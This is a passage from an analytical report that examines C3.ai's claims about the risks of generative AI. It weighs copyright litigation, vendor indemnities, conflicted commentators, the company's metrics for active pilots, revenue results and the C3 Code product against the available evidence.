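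The litigation may well last the decade, but nearly all of it targets companies that build AI. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes dozens of suits over the training and development of models, and the $1.5 billion came from a developer. Siebel warned corporate *users* of "virtually unlimited IP liability", and the main rulings so far do not support his warning.

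The clearest exception is Tesla. In October 2024 Elon Musk showed an AI-generated image for 11 seconds at the launch of the company's Cybercab, and Alcon Entertainment, the production company that owns *Blade Runner 2049*, sued him and Tesla. In February 2026 a federal judge in California let the copyright claim go ahead, Reason (2026) reported. Besides its claim over the finished picture, Alcon alleges "literal copying" of an image from the film, or of the whole film, to make the picture, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The judge has not found Tesla liable, and using AI to make a promotional picture in the style of a famous film is very different from asking it about spare parts. Still, a business that uses AI for advertising can't assume that only the developer will be sued.

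### Who pays if a customer is sued

C3.ai's rivals responded to the copyright concern with indemnities, which are promises to pay a customer's legal costs and damages. Microsoft announced one on 7 September 2023, the day after Siebel first spoke of unlimited liability. It covered paying customers of its Copilot assistants if they used the built-in filters. Google followed in October and OpenAI in November. OpenAI's indemnity covered ChatGPT Enterprise and companies that build software on its models, but not users of the free chatbot. Microsoft then extended its indemnity to customers running OpenAI's models on Azure if they adopted the safeguards it required.

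Indemnities did more to reduce customers' copyright risk than C3.ai's retrieval did, because they can cover claims that arise from a model's training. But OpenAI's terms have excluded cases in which the customer had no right to the material it put in, or combined the output with another company's product. A customer that uses GPT through C3.ai's software therefore has to check whether the indemnity still applies, and under which version of the contract.

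Falcon and Llama 2 can be downloaded, and a company that runs either on its own computers gets the best protection against leaks, because no passage has to be sent outside the company. But the developers released these models "as is", with no promise to pay if a copyright owner sues.

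## How commentators, investors and customers judged the claims

Most published comment addressed only whether C3.ai was a good business, not whether the risks were real or whether the company's product removed them. Several of the people who praised or attacked the company stood to gain if others believed them.

### Critics and admirers with a stake

The harshest attack came from the hedge fund Kerrisdale Capital, before Siebel had drawn up his list of risks. Kerrisdale published a report against C3.ai in March 2023 and wrote to the company's auditor, Deloitte, and to the SEC in early April. It claimed that C3.ai relied on outdated analytics models and was failing to win customers and sales partners, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai’s 2023 Rally Comes to a Grinding Halt as Kerrisdale Short Report* (2023). In the letter, Kerrisdale also alleged "highly aggressive accounting" that concealed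 a worsening business, according to Accounting Today's *C3.ai plunges after short-seller alleges accounting issues*. C3.ai's shares fell 38% in two days. Siebel said on Bloomberg Radio that there was "not a word of truth" in the letter and called it an attempt to manipulate the share price, according to Bloomberg's *C3.ai CEO Calls Short-Seller Report ‘Stock Price Manipulation’* (2023).

Kerrisdale was a short seller that profited when the shares fell, and it was open about this, as Crawley (2023) notes in *C3.ai Stock Plummets*. Siebel, a large shareholder, had the opposite interest. Neither interest shows who was right about the accounts. Kerrisdale's complaint about old analytics models is little evidence about hallucination or leaks, because C3 Generative AI had only just gone on sale.

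Alan Murray, then chief executive of Fortune, gave the warmest account after two days at C3.ai's customer conference in Florida. Gordon and Murray (2024), in *C3.ai CEO Tom Siebel outlines how AI will transform companies*, describe Siebel's talk as one of the most coherent explanations of the subject Murray had heard. According to Siebel, business software first showed companies their past performance, predictive AI then let them forecast, and generative AI now lets everyone in the company query those forecasts in plain language.

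Murray wrote that Siebel acknowledged the familiar risks and believed RAG would "soon" solve them. That claim is more modest than C3.ai's own announcements, which had described the problems as solved since May 2023, though the wording may be Murray's. Murray offered no test of it, and he disclosed that C3.ai was a Fortune partner, which gave Fortune a commercial reason to cover the company favorably.

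The best outside endorsement of the technology came much later, when C3 AI (2026) announced that Forrester, a research firm, had named it a leader among AI platforms in the third quarter of 2026, with the highest score of 15 suppliers for its current product. This counts in C3.ai's favour and fits poorly with Kerrisdale's description of its technology as outdated. But the ranking only compares products with one another, so the highest-scoring product can still invent answers.

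### Horan's question

On C3 AI's call of 6 December 2023, Timothy Horan of Oppenheimer asked what the main obstacle to adopting generative AI was, and Siebel replied with his list of "hobgoblins". Horan then asked what customers still needed before they would start adopting it, if C3 AI had pretty much resolved these problems for them.

Siebel said C3.ai had closed some generative AI sales in as little as 24 hours, could bring an application live in four to eight weeks for about $250,000, and let customers keep it if they liked it. He expected about 70% of pilots to lead to continuing use and didn't name an obstacle.

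This was a weak answer, because the AI governance committees that were slowing C3.ai's sales were examining the risks the company said it had removed. If its evidence was convincing, C3.ai's product should have passed these reviews faster than its rivals' products, but Siebel gave no figures to show that it had.

He did reveal one likely obstacle. He said many of the early buyers were already C3.ai customers, but he expected nine out of ten future buyers to be new. An existing customer has already vetted C3.ai and connected its data to the platform. A new one has to do both before it can get an answer about a paper machine or a bond portfolio, even if hallucination is no longer a problem.

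Constellation Research's *C3.ai's next move* (2023), published the next day, argued that the main difficulty was turning pilots into revenue. C3.ai had stopped relying on subscriptions worth millions of dollars and now charged mainly for the computing time customers used. A pilot therefore brought in little money unless the customer later used the software heavily. The article called the company "more a steady climb than a revenue rocket ship". It repeated Siebel's list of risks but did not examine whether the product dealt with them.

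### What counts as an active pilot

C3.ai's early sales of generative AI were small. By 6 September 2023 the company had signed 12 agreements for the product, eight of them in the quarter to July, according to C3 AI (2023). It was also pursuing more than 140 prospects. It offered to install any of 28 versions within 12 weeks for $250,000, and at that price 12 agreements would come to $3 million, about 4% of one quarter's revenue.

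Investors were unimpressed that evening because of C3.ai's spending plans, not because of safety. The company had dropped its goal of an adjusted profit by the spring to spend more on promoting generative AI, and its shares at first fell more than 10%, according to SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI shares sink as plans to invest in generative AI cut* (2023).

In the following quarter the company signed 20 generative AI pilots. It said that overall, 103 of the 109 pilots it had ever signed were still "active". Juho Parkkinen, the chief financial officer, said on the December call that a pilot counted as active if it was in its original term of three to six months, the customer had extended it by a month or two, it had become a lasting contract, or the two sides were negotiating one.

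A new pilot almost automatically counts as active under this definition. C3.ai started 36 pilots in the quarter to October and 24 in the quarter before, so 60 of the 109 pilots were at most six months old. Most of these would have counted as active even if the customers were already disappointed.

Siebel called the 70% target for pilot conversions a "guesstimate" based on the pilots that had converted and those the company thought would. Parkkinen said conversion rates were "getting close" to it. Siebel warned that the free trial on Amazon's marketplace would have a lower conversion rate, since many people would try it for five minutes and leave.

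*C3.ai, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives comparable figures for July 2025. By then C3 AI called its pilots "initial production deployments", which makes a trial sound more like a finished installation.

| | End of October 2023 | End of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots signed to date | 109 | 374 |
| Active | 103 (94%) | 266 (71%) |
| No longer active | 6 | 108 |
| Signed in the latest quarter | 36 | 28 |
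| Revenue in the latest quarter | $73.2 million | $70.3 million |

The 71% includes pilots still under way, on extension or in negotiation, so it is not a conversion rate and doesn't show that C3.ai hit its target. If the 28 newest pilots were all still running, at most 238 of the 346 older ones, or 69%, had led to lasting contracts. That would be a respectable result for business software, but the true share was lower if any of the 238 were still on extension or in negotiation, and C3.ai's figures don't show how much lower.

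Both columns also cover all of C3.ai's applications, including the forecasting software it sold long before ChatGPT, so you can't tell from them how many customers kept C3 Generative AI.

Siebel named some customers who had tried the software. In December 2023, he said that Con Edison, the New York utility, had put two generative AI pilots into regular use to help workers find answers about smart meters, service levels and infrastructure. He said that Nucor, the steelmaker, had completed a pilot on workplace health and safety, but he did not say that it had kept the software. When Nucor expanded its contract in 2025, C3.ai described the work as planning, inventory and scheduling.

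Con Edison's decision is the better evidence, since a company that pays to continue after two trials has presumably found the product useful. But Con Edison had been a C3.ai customer since 2017, and the account comes from the seller. Siebel gave no error rate for either company.

### Why sales cannot measure safety

Even a reliable conversion rate would be weak evidence about leaks or invented answers, because a short trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a product shows someone a confidential record once in every 10,000 questions. A pilot with 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of having no leaks, so the product would probably look safe to the customer. If the customer then signs and its staff ask 50,000 questions a year, they can expect about five leaks in that time.

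Weak sales don't necessarily mean a product is unsafe, either. A customer may turn down a safe product because it costs too much or because Microsoft's assistant is already on its employees' computers.

C3.ai's revenue in the quarter to July 2025 was $70.3 million, 19% lower than a year earlier. Analysts had expected $94.5 million, according to Wccftech. About a quarter of the revenue came from demonstration copies of its applications, which C3.ai sold to partners to show to their customers and to large clients that wanted to encourage adoption internally. Sales of demonstration copies are even weaker evidence than other sales of how well the software answers questions.

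Siebel called the results "completely unacceptable". He blamed about 70% of the shortfall on disruption from a reorganisation of the sales staff and 30% on his own reduced involvement. Constellation Research's *C3 AI cuts Q1 revenue outlook, revamps sales org* (2025) reports that an autoimmune disease had damaged his eyesight. His explanation suits him because it doesn't blame the product. But if it is right, revenue fell by almost a fifth without the software becoming less accurate or secure, so sales don't measure either quality.

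Stephen Ehikian, a former Salesforce executive who had been acting head of the US government's General Services Administration, succeeded Siebel as chief executive of C3.ai in September 2025. Siebel took the job back on 8 May 2026, and Ehikian stayed on as president. In the last quarter before Siebel's return, the company signed only nine new pilots and converted seven existing ones.

### The dispute over the 95% figure

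On the September 2025 call, Siebel also disputed a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) report that said around 95% of companies' generative AI projects were producing no return, according to Wccftech. He told investors that most of C3.ai's LLM projects succeeded, and he credited the company's platform, which he said had solved the usual problems, including hallucination and access rights.

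C3.ai's projects may well have done better than average, but Siebel gave no success rate and did not say what he counted as success. The count of 266 active pilots doesn't show how many succeeded, since a pilot can be active without having earned the customer any money.

Siebel's explanation is the weaker part of his argument. The MIT figure, as reported, measured financial return, and a project can fail to pay for itself without giving false answers. An assistant that is always right but saves each employee two minutes a month will not earn back $250,000. To show that his remedies made the difference, Siebel would have needed to compare similar projects with and without them, or at least to show that hallucinations and leaks caused the other companies' projects to fail.

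### C3 Code and the old list

By the time Siebel returned, C3.ai had a new product to promote, C3 Code, which went on sale on 8 April 2026. A user describes an application in plain English, and AI agents write the software, connect it to the company's data and put it into operation. On 2 December, Siebel declared C3 Code the product that C3.ai sells. According to 24/7 Wall St., he called the change the most important to the business model since he founded the company.

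He also said C3 Code was already bringing in revenue, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO confirms C3 Code is live and generating revenue* (2026) points out that the company gave no figure. Total revenue for the quarter to October was $53.2 million, 29% less than a year earlier. C3.ai withdrew its full-year forecast because the change made revenue harder to predict, and its shares fell 34.5% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance as SueWallSt Investigates Potential Claims* (2026). SueWallSt, a law firm's platform for finding shareholders with possible claims, announced an investigation on 4 December. It too stands to gain from bad news, and its notice identified no lawsuit or finding against C3.ai.

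The price has come down a long way from the $250,000 pilot. C3 Code now starts at $1,000 a month for unlimited users, though heavy use can cost more. C3 AI's *C3 Code Data Sheet* (2026) still covers some of the risks that Siebel warned about in 2023, but it leaves out the most prominent ones:

| Siebel's complaint about LLMs | What the data sheet offers |
|---|---|
| Weak access control | Access rights that depend on the user's role |
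| No traceability | Audit trails |
| Text only | Connections to business databases such as Oracle, Salesforce and Snowflake |
| Dependence on one LLM | A choice of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, Llama and others |
| Data exfiltration | No direct promise, but applications can run on the customer's own infrastructure |
| Hallucination | No direct promise |
| IP liability | No direct promise |

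An audit trail also differs from the source links that Siebel used to promise. It records what a user or an agent did, which helps investigators only after something has gone wrong. C3 Code can add source links by building C3 Generative AI's retrieval into an application. The older product then becomes a component of the application, and its limits still apply.

Hallucination matters at least as much here as it did in 2023, because the LLM now writes the software as well as the answers. If a chatbot counts goods on order as goods in the warehouse, one answer is wrong, but if the LLM writes that mistake into a stock report, every total is wrong. C3 AI also advertises agents that adjust inventory and production schedules "without human intervention at each step". Such an agent could use the inflated total and fail to reorder.

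The natural safeguard is for an engineer to read the code first. C3 AI's product page includes that step and describes the generated code as ready for technical review. But C3 AI's *C3 Code FAQs* (2026) promises "No coding required" and says one person can now do in hours what used to take a team weeks or months. A business analyst who can't program can't review the code, so a careful customer will still have to spend some of the promised savings on an engineer.

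C3 AI's main evidence that C3 Code beats its rivals is a comparison by an LLM. In March 2026 the company had Anthropic's Claude score four products from their documentation and other published material, which is no substitute for running the software. C3 Code got 9.2 out of 10, Palantir 7.7, OpenAI's Codex 6.0 and Anthropic's own Claude Code 5.2. The six scoring categories did not include accuracy or data security. C3 AI announced that C3 Code "led every dimension evaluated", but the company's own table shows it tied with Palantir on suitability for large businesses and with Codex on the depth of its AI agents.
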